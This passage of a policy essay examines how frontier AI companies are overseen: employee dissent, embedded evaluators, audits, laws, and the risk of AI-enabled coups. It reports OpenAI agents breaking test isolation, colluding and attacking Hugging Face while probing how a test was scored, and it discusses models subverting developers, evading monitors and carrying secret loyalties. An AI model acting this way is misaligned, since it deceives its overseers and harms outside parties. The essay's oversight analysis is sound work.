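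The public record fits more than one explanation. The researchers were unusually outspoken and say they heard different, vague reasons, as one would expect if the company had wanted them gone and looked for grounds. But there had been a real leak, and a company investigating it would take an interest in deleted messages to the person it suspected. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company can find a real breach of policy and treat it more harshly because of who committed it.

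It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used disappearing messages, which Korbak calls basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If it kept quieter employees who had done the same, retaliation would become a much more likely explanation. An independent reviewer could also read the investigation file and report whether it supports the dismissals, without publishing company secrets.

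After the dismissals, the three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees, and on 8 October they published the letter. In it they ask the company to go ahead with embedding outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning visible and to let its researchers talk openly with outside ones. OpenAI replied that it agreed. Mowshowitz observes on his blog, thezvi, that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. The three also ask for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would be a better test of OpenAI's sincerity, because employees could see whether the company followed them.

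Even if the dismissals were fully justified, they may make other employees less willing to speak. Employees who cannot tell which conversation led to the three dismissals have to treat all such conversations as risky, which raises r in the condition above. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the reaction is plausible.

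Whistleblower law would probably not have helped them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that California protects disclosures made to the government or inside the company, but not those made to private groups or the press. He was unaware of any law that covers disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan (2026), who quotes Bullock in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, notes that AI companies are starting to invite such organisations in. An employee may therefore have a duty to talk to an evaluator but no protection for a similar conversation outside that duty.

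On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to reply by 13 November. Three days after that deadline, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. All three researchers criticised the terms, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, another post on Mowshowitz's blog. One of the evaluators, Apollo Research, may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

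### Signing a letter or walking out

Employees can also put pressure on a company without disclosing anything. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for AI development to slow down so that safety research could keep up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", put the number of signatories at 1,386, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies.

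Signing a joint letter is safer than reporting, because a company can dismiss three researchers and carry on, but dismissing hundreds at once would hurt it badly. The signatories also asked for a slowdown across the whole industry, so they did not have to accuse their own employers of anything. Because it makes no such accusation, a letter of this kind gives a board or regulator no hidden test result to investigate. It does show how many people are worried, which may be useful to directors whose executives have been telling them that only a few malcontents object.

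Jacob Coxon went further in early September, when he resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, publicly said he was right. Congress responded more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Within days, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

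It's hard to say how much of this was Coxon's doing. Senate leaders had been working on a bill since at least July, and AI companies were disclosing new incidents that month. Coxon told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him. So his resignation may have had such an effect partly because other people had already established what OpenAI's agents did. A resignation is good evidence that someone is sincerely worried, but it doesn't show that they are right about the danger.

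Resigning also has a downside for the public. Coxon can no longer see Anthropic's test results or object to the next launch, and the person who replaces him may be less worried. If the most conscientious employees keep leaving, a company's staff will gradually become people who are comfortable with what it does, whatever it looks for when hiring.

### Whether a mission produces objectors

A company that recruits people who care about safety might expect more of its staff to speak up. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that loyal members of an organisation are more likely to complain and slower to leave, because they want to put it right. Wiblin thinks staff opinion already restrains AI companies, which fear that employees who come to see them as the bad guys will be more likely to leave and harder to replace.

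But people can also be loyal to a company because they believe in its mission. Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young (2013) found that participants asked to write about the value of loyalty were less willing to report wrongdoing than those asked to write about the value of fairness. In 2023, nearly all the staff of OpenAI, a company founded to benefit humanity, sided with Sam Altman against its board.

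An employee who thinks humanity is safer if her own company wins the AI race has a reason to stay silent that whistleblower protection doesn't remove. Suppose preventing a certain harm is worth 20 million to her and a public report has a 10% chance of preventing it, so the report is worth 2 million. If she also believes the scandal would help a more reckless rival and values that damage at 3 million, she will not go public even when retaliation is impossible. She may still object inside the company, which would cause no scandal. Hiring people who believe in the mission could therefore lead to more internal objections and fewer public ones.

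To find out, researchers could copy the Zambian recruitment experiment and advertise similar jobs in two ways, one stressing the company's mission and the other the pay. Later, with the company's agreement, they could plant believable evidence that a colleague had hidden a test failure where the recruits would find it. They could then record who told a manager, who went to the board when the manager did nothing, and who kept quiet. They would also have to follow recruits who resigned, because a survey of those who stayed would miss the employees most likely to object.

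## Outside evaluators, auditors and the law

Unlike an employee who suspects a colleague of hiding a test failure, outside evaluators don't work for the company that would have to admit it. Their job is also easier than that of a board trying to judge its chief executive's character, because they can check whether the company's claims are true without assessing anyone's motives.

When Miles Brundage (then at OpenAI), Shahar Avin and dozens of colleagues wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), AI companies were publishing ethical principles that nobody outside could hold them to. They called for verifiable claims instead, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. An example is "we tested this model for hacking ability before any employee used it", whereas "we take safety seriously" is too vague to check. They proposed ten ways to make claims easier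 to check, including outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and shared records of incidents.

A cynical chief executive can make a verifiable claim as easily as a conscientious one can. If outsiders can check the claim, they don't need to know which kind of executive made it. But they learn nothing about matters the company has made no claims about.

### Checking one claim

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has agreed to examine four claims about OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reproduces the claims on thezvi. One is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", where subversion means covertly working against their developers' intentions.

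The evidence would include records of what the models did when OpenAI's staff used them and of the behaviour OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim. OpenAI and Apollo would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an attempt, or OpenAI could describe any awkward case as an ordinary mistake.

A log with no attempts in it is harder to interpret, because the monitor may have missed some. Apollo could estimate how often the monitor misses attempts by planting examples of subversion in the records and counting how many it flags. Suppose it flags 60% of them. If models had made five attempts and the monitor missed each independently, it would have missed all five only about 1% of the time, but it would have missed a single attempt 40% of the time. A clean log would therefore be good evidence against frequent subversion but weak evidence against a single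 attempt. A monitor that flags only 20% would miss all five attempts about a third of the time. These figures may be too optimistic, since a capable model's attempts could be harder to detect than the planted examples.

The wording of the claim also matters. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. An attempt by another model, or outside the set period, would not disprove the claim.

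### Levels of assurance

An auditor would look at more than one claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outsiders with secure access to confidential information should verify what the leading AI companies say about safety and security, and judge their practices against the companies' own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

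- people misusing a model, for example for cyberattacks
- models behaving in ways nobody intended
- theft of models or users' data
- wider social harms, such as addiction to AI.

The audits would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. A model can pass all its tests and still be dangerous if thieves can copy it or if executives ignore the results.

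Readers of an audit also need to know how much it proves, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At Level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine more of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at Level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

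The audits companies can buy today still depend partly on the honesty of the people being audited. An auditor at level 1 may catch a company that is careless or lies clumsily, but a company that prepares a consistent set of false records could well pass.

Audits at higher levels need more access. Auditors might see a model's internals, how the company trained it, how much computing power each project received, and the records of governance decisions, and they would interview staff. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises. Developers have some reason to be careful, because evaluators are attractive targets for hackers. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

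An audit can also go out of date within days. If auditors found in March that nobody could copy a model, and the company moved it to a new data centre in April, the finding would no longer be reliable. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. Auditors would periodically review slow-moving matters such as governance, return after a major release or accident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily.

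The proposal also has rules to keep auditors independent, such as disclosing financial ties, waiting before taking a job at a company they have audited, and using standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues think there is an urgent need for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, as the trial in Gujarat did. A separate nonprofit would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

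Some of the people behind the proposal would probably get work from it. The listed authors include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, three of the four organisations that have since agreed to assess OpenAI, although being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. They are right that experts need to read the confidential facts, but they have an interest in which experts are chosen.

### The Hugging Face investigation

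The best-documented case of outsiders examining an AI company's failure began when OpenAI's agents, during the company's own tests, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and only on 20 July did OpenAI establish that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI let METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate, and METR published their findings on 26 August. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another. But about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

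This benefited the public. The claim that the agents were isolated was precise enough to check, and the records showed it was false. The investigators did not need to know whether anyone at OpenAI had been negligent or dishonest.

But they had very little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers first got two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in total. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) If the three had split the 70,000 messages and files between them and read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important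 details.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI to let them into the building and give them the records. They could analyse the messages that OpenAI had kept and shown them, but would have had trouble noticing if any were missing.

Hugging Face had seen the attack from its own side and could have contradicted a false account, which made a cover-up harder. A failure confined to OpenAI's computers would have no outside witness. California's lawsuit describes the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has yet tested that figure, but the August investigation covered only one of the alleged incidents.

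A company could agree before the next investigation what outsiders will see, so that it isn't negotiating over access when it has the most to hide. METR published a proposal on 28 July setting out what outside investigators should find out and what access they might need.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors whose access to a company's training, testing and deployment of models is much like an employee's. They are meant to be in place before any damage is done. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

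Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal.

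| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Employees they may consult | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them | Those OpenAI has authorised | Those OpenAI has approved |
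| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | Its own report, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| Main limits | Redactions of customer data, legally privileged material and some design details | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |

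METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two can agree on the scope. On thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, and that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, so Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work.

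Anthropic's arrangement is clearly stronger, but not all its evaluators have METR's freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and METR is the only organisation in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's tier before concluding anything from its silence.

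#### Talking to staff

Conversations with employees matter because evaluators often don't know what to ask for. An engineer may mention over lunch that nobody has looked at a particular log since June. Apollo is much less likely to hear this, because it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on OpenAI's approved list, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. These employees cannot talk substantively to Apollo without OpenAI finding out, and some probably fear retaliation after the October dismissals. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

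OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Those relationships may deepen, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for a fuller assessment in early 2027. But Transluce also states that its present access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Altman had pledged employee-like access.

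#### Who pays

Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, which covers only the cost of computing and facilities. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so displeasing a developer probably wouldn't threaten its finances. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat before the trial, neither organisation needs a reputation for leniency to win its next fee. But both need developers to invite them back, and an organisation that exists to study frontier models may value access as much as money.

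Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The consulting firm Accenture, one of its evaluators, formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to sell services built on Anthropic's models. A damaging report could cost Accenture far more than an evaluation fee.

#### Who hears bad news, and who can act on it

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic directly. If Anthropic removes something, METR can describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks this was justified. Transluce will give its complete findings, including anything it cannot publish, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and it can take complaints directly to that committee. This addresses a weakness in OpenAI's internal structure by giving the directors information from someone the chief executive does not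 employ.

The restriction on internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will hear nothing about it. If companies increasingly keep their most capable models internal, as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed, evaluators will be least able to speak publicly about the models outsiders know least about.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But the company could launch a flawed model during the delay, so a fair rule would let the evaluator publish at once if the company launched before fixing the flaw.

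The terms Transluce has published don't let it stop a release. It can warn the committee, which can hold back a release until OpenAI deals with its safety concerns. As Anthropic has described METR's role there, METR can only inspect and publish. Anthropic compares this arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks, but those inspectors work for an authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business. METR would have to rely on customers, directors or politicians to react to what it published.

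#### Access and evidence

Evaluators with complete access can still reach poor conclusions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of such access useful. A report that finds no fault is useful evidence only if the evaluators would probably have found a fault if there were one.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If the evaluators would find such a fault 80% of the time, a clean report should lower that estimate to about 5%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, perhaps because they had six days and a list of approved staff, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. Two reports with identical conclusions can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust, and only the evaluators can explain why.

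Some of the new terms help with this. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A company with nothing to hide has a reason to grant most requests, so a long list of refusals would look suspicious. But it would not prove that OpenAI was hiding something, because OpenAI may have honest security reasons for refusing.

Outside testers can also find weaknesses that companies miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. He had one well-defined target and time to work on it. Evaluators asked to look for problems in general may find less, unless they choose their targets as carefully.

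### When verification misleads

Critics of verification worry that it could leave the public worse off. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that competition tempts companies to exaggerate how well their systems work or how responsible they are, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. Technical verification is supposed to solve the problem, but they argue that it rests on fallacies that give dishonest developers loopholes, and that people then trust the process more than they should.

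A company might prove that the model it sells is the one evaluators tested. Customers could conclude that the model is safe, even though the tests were easy and the proof showed only that it was the same model. Or a company might invite evaluators to examine its public models, and tell them nothing false, while it runs its most dangerous model on internal projects. A clean report can also weaken accountability, because executives who launch a harmful model can cite it and deny that anyone could have known.

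*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that would address several of these problems. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models used only internally. They would choose their own criteria rather than confirm tests the company had picked, and each report would state its scope and level of assurance. Readers of an honest level 1 report would learn that the auditors had relied heavily on the company's information.

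These answers work better against selective honesty than against lying. A company that shows auditors only its best model would have to explain the others, but a company that falsified its records might still pass at levels 1 and 2. Paris and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against the kinds of audit now available. Readers may also ignore an audit's stated limits and remember only that the company passed, much as officials who believe in the polygraph may relax their other precautions.

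This is a reason to distrust a clean report, but not to do without evaluators. The Hugging Face investigators had poor access and unreliable tools, but the public still learned that 700 agents had taken part in an attack. An adverse finding is useful even when the process is weak, because a company rarely gains by letting evaluators find faults that aren't there. A favourable finding needs a much stronger process. Paris and colleagues themselves want more rigorous verification that includes non-technical methods, which is fairly close to what Brundage and colleagues propose.

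### What the law adds

All these evaluators have access because companies allow it, and the companies can withdraw it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, does little to change this because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work, with an independent board committee overseeing the findings.

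It also leaves the important terms undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, test a few of them under a narrow contract and report that they work. Desai's own company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, a much easier standard to meet than Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

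California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also assess the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send the state a summary every quarter. They don't have to hire an auditor, but they must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

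The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. That fine cannot, by Becker's condition, deter a company from a single false statement worth $20 million to it, even if the state is certain to find out. The law may work better by creating a record, because a company that sends the state a false summary has to keep every later summary consistent with it, and employees can compare what the company wrote with what they saw.

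New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small compared with the value of an early launch.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. AB 1405 proposed a public register in which AI auditors would have to enrol and a way for people to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury could have used its model's certificate as a defence. That defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, unless the attorney general was quick to withdraw licences.

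The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. A 5% chance of that fine is an expected loss of €75 million, which outweighs a gain of €20 million.

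The Commission can also demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These experts do not need the company's invitation, and the Commission can act on a bad report even if the company's board will not. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator.

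These powers are new, and to use them well a regulator needs experts and has to know what to look for. Charnock and colleagues note that both SB 53 and the EU code call for information about how companies use models internally but don't specify what companies must disclose. They suggest asking, among other things, how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to a company's training systems a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can fool its monitors. Companies could publish summaries and give regulators the details.

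The EU's strongest power, to withdraw models, may also not cover internal use. The AI Act mainly governs models that companies place on the European market, and it generally does not count a model as placed there if a company uses it purely for internal work that its products don't depend on. California's law explicitly covers internal use, but it relies on the company's own summary and a fine of up to $1 million, and the state's regulator cannot withdraw a model. A developer could therefore keep its most dangerous model for internal use without either regulator being able to withdraw it.

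## When internal governance can replace knowledge of intentions

If no regulator can withdraw a model that a company uses only internally, the public has to rely on the company's own structure or on the good intentions of the people who run it. Suppose the chief executive has bad aims and nobody knows it. The theories and trials described so far suggest that a structure can still produce good conduct from this person if four conditions hold, though nobody has tested the four together:

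- Somebody can see the act before it becomes irreversible.
- The chief executive does not control whoever does the checking.
- The penalty outweighs the gain, or somebody can block the act.
- The act needs the cooperation of people who may refuse.

Timing matters because a board can still recover the money from a padded expense claim a year later, but it cannot recover a dangerous model once criminals have copied it.

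Whether the board hears the truth depends on who controls the auditor. The auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them. A chief executive who cannot dismiss an auditor may still have some control by deciding which records the auditor sees.

A penalty has to satisfy Becker's condition, which is difficult when the gain is in the billions. A block removes the gain, so it works equally well whether the executive stands to make 1 million or 1 billion.

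The need for cooperation protects the other three conditions. A board's order to stop a launch has no effect unless engineers obey it, and a leader who could run the company alone could ignore the board, delete the records and lock the auditors out. One person can commit smaller misconduct without help. An auditor in Gujarat could invent a reading, for example, but the reforms still worked because no auditor had the power to abolish the inspections.

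### Five acts by a chief executive

The table applies these conditions to a company with better controls than most. The company has a board that the chief executive did not choose, internal auditors who report to that board, and outside evaluators with access as broad as METR's at Anthropic.

| Act | Visible in time? | Independent checker? | Penalty or block large enough? | Needs people who may refuse? | Controls |
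|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a required test | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a missing result stops the launch | Usually | Suffice |
| Hiding an incident | Often not | Yes, but reliant on the company's records | Rarely | Depends on how many people know | Help |
| Releasing a model despite a warning | Yes for a public launch, often not for internal use | Yes | Yes, if the board blocks it | Many for a launch, fewer for internal use | Suffice for a launch, help for internal use |
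| Building a model with a hidden loyalty to its makers | Hard to detect | Only with access to training data and code | Unlikely, as the gain could be enormous | Fewer as AI does more of the work | Help now, may fail later |
| Using AI to seize power | Perhaps only during preparations | Not once the leader has taken control | No, if the attempt succeeds | Yes, until AI replaces them | Help beforehand, fail once the leader can act without other people |

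A missing test result is easy to notice. The company can set its release system to block anything without a test result and two signatures. A chief executive who wanted to get round this would have to persuade engineers to change the software. Like other checks on procedure, the requirement does not ensure that the testers try hard to find a fault.

Incidents are harder because the harm has begun by the time anyone can hide it. Auditors may find the records, and an outside victim may speak up, as Hugging Face did. But if only three people know about a failure on the company's own computers and each would lose by disclosing it, it could stay hidden for a long time, and California's maximum fine of $1 million would not persuade them to disclose it.

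An independent board has a good chance of stopping a public launch, but the chief executive and a few engineers might start using the same model internally before the directors or evaluators knew about it.

### The protection that comes from needing people

Suppose a plan needs 20 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

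1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If each person independently has a 10% chance of refusing, a plan that needs only two people would meet a refusal just 19% of the time. A plan that needs a larger group is more likely to meet one, and the company gets this protection without testing anyone's character to find out who would refuse. The 10% figure is not wildly optimistic, since nearly a quarter of the students in the Amsterdam experiment refused to take part or reported it, although they had much less to lose than an employee with millions in shares.

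The calculation assumes that the leader cannot replace anyone who refuses. If the leader can ask one substitute for each job, and substitutes are just as likely to refuse, the chance that any particular job goes undone falls to 1%. The chance of stopping the plan then falls from 88% to 18%.

Shared loyalties can do even more damage. Suppose all 20 people believe humanity will be safer if their company wins the AI race, and they always reach the same decision. Each person still refuses 10% of the time, but because they all refuse together, the plan now fails only 10% of the time. Real groups fall somewhere between this and full independence. A company that recruits heavily for belief in its mission probably moves closer to deciding as one, and so does a leader who handpicks a team. Employees may also refuse to cooperate with the wrong side, as OpenAI's did when its board dismissed Sam Altman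 in November 2023.

AI can replace most of the people. If obedient AI systems take over 18 of the 20 jobs, only two people are left who might refuse, and the chance that at least one of them does drops to 19%. The company could train the systems to refuse too, but 18 copies of one model will probably all make the same choice, so they add about as much protection as one more person. If that model also had a 10% chance of refusing, the total chance of a refusal would be 27%, and a leader who controlled the model's training could reduce that.

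### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers an extreme case of this. It argues that AI systems better than the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials would be best placed to do this. The paper makes no claim about how many of them would want to.

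Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators depend on others. Soldiers often refuse to join coups, and officials sometimes refuse orders. In 1973, two senior American law officers left their jobs rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. The next in line did dismiss him, which shows that refusal may not stop a leader who can find a substitute. Davidson and colleagues think advanced AI could supply as many substitutes as a leader wanted.

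This could start innocently. In one scenario, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would reduce productivity. The system will then help with unethical but legal requests, which may include giving the next model a secret loyalty.

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person or group without disclosing this. Davidson and colleagues fear that a chief executive could order the company's AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. Such models might eventually run weapons for an army whose tests had found nothing wrong with them.

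In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed, partly because of the technical work involved. There is now some evidence that simpler versions are feasible. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models that auditors miss when they can only question the model. They also report that a frontier model in public use systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That alone does not prove a secret loyalty, because the model might have picked up the habit without anyone intending it.

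Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range of these loyalties, from a model that takes one fixed action when it meets a particular trigger to one that constantly judges for itself how to help whoever it secretly serves. A coup would probably need something close to the second kind, and the early demonstrations don't show that anyone can build it undetected.

The best defence depends on who is trying to insert a secret loyalty. An outsider has to tamper with the training data, the code or the finished model, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes the hopeful argument that the defenders control every place where this could happen. They can restrict access, review code and require several people to approve changes. These controls are much less reassuring when the threat is a chief executive who is in charge of the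 defenders than when it is a foreign spy.

Auditors therefore need deep access. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams with the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors also need to check for secret loyalty to the developer, which Apollo's assessment at OpenAI could miss because it tests whether models covertly work against their developers.

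The third danger is exclusive access to the best AI. A chief executive might keep the strongest model for personal use, on the grounds that wider access would be insecure, and ask it how to outmanoeuvre the board. The directors would have only weaker systems to advise them.

#### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want companies to train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Models should also refuse to help executives escape their board's supervision. Companies would record how staff used powerful models and review the records, and models would alert independent people if someone asked for help with a coup.

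Security rules would apply to the most senior executives too. One team might write the document describing how a model should behave, another would turn it into training data, and a third would train the model, so no single team could easily insert a loyalty. Several people would review the code. The company would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and keep copies of it in several places, which would reveal later tampering. Davidson and colleagues accept that two people could still conspire to write and approve malicious code.

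Other safeguards would ensure that leaders still need other people's cooperation. Employees would keep some influence over development even after AI could replace them. The board, many employees and outside auditors would have access to the same strategic advice from AI as the chief executive. Armed forces would buy AI from several independent developers, and no one person would command enough AI-controlled weapons to stage a coup.

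#### Objections

One objection is that anyone powerful enough to attempt a coup could remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues accept this risk but think some safeguards would be hard to remove. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, and it is hard to justify scrapping a precaution that costs almost nothing. They also suspect that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so preventing such opportunities might stop most attempts. This is plausible, but it gives little reassurance about a leader who plans years ahead. Contracts also restrain a head of state more than a chief executive, who can often rewrite the company's own rules.

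Another objection appeared in the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post that introduced the research. One reader worried that politicians would use the danger of a coup as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI companies. Another replied that only one person or small group can win a contest for power and alliances easily break down, so nearly everybody would do better to join forces against a takeover. That is sound advice for most people, but a president who expects to win has no reason to follow it.

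A more unusual objection is that preventing a human coup could make things worse if the coup would have prevented an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A coup that reliably prevented an AI takeover could then be the lesser harm if the AI takeover was otherwise more than 10% likely. The reply in the comments is that, to seize power, a coup leader would have to trust AI systems and could not have many people watch them, since most people would oppose the plan. The attempt would therefore give disloyal AI systems an excellent opportunity to take over. This seems right. Audits for hidden aims protect against both dangers, though some other measures against coups could make an AI takeover more likely.

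One commenter would rather build AI that has its own idea of a good purpose and resists anyone who tries to misuse it. This would make the leader's intentions matter less. But whoever trained the AI would have to choose its values, and another commenter pointed out that a bad choice might be impossible to correct.

### Obedient AI and bad principals

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this general difficulty the bad principal problem. It defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system does what its developer intended. Better alignment normally makes a system safer, but if the developer wants to misuse the system, better alignment makes it more useful for that and less likely to cause an accident that would deter the developer. Solving the second of Bostrom's agency problems, getting AI to serve the project that built it, could therefore make a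 failure to solve the first more dangerous.

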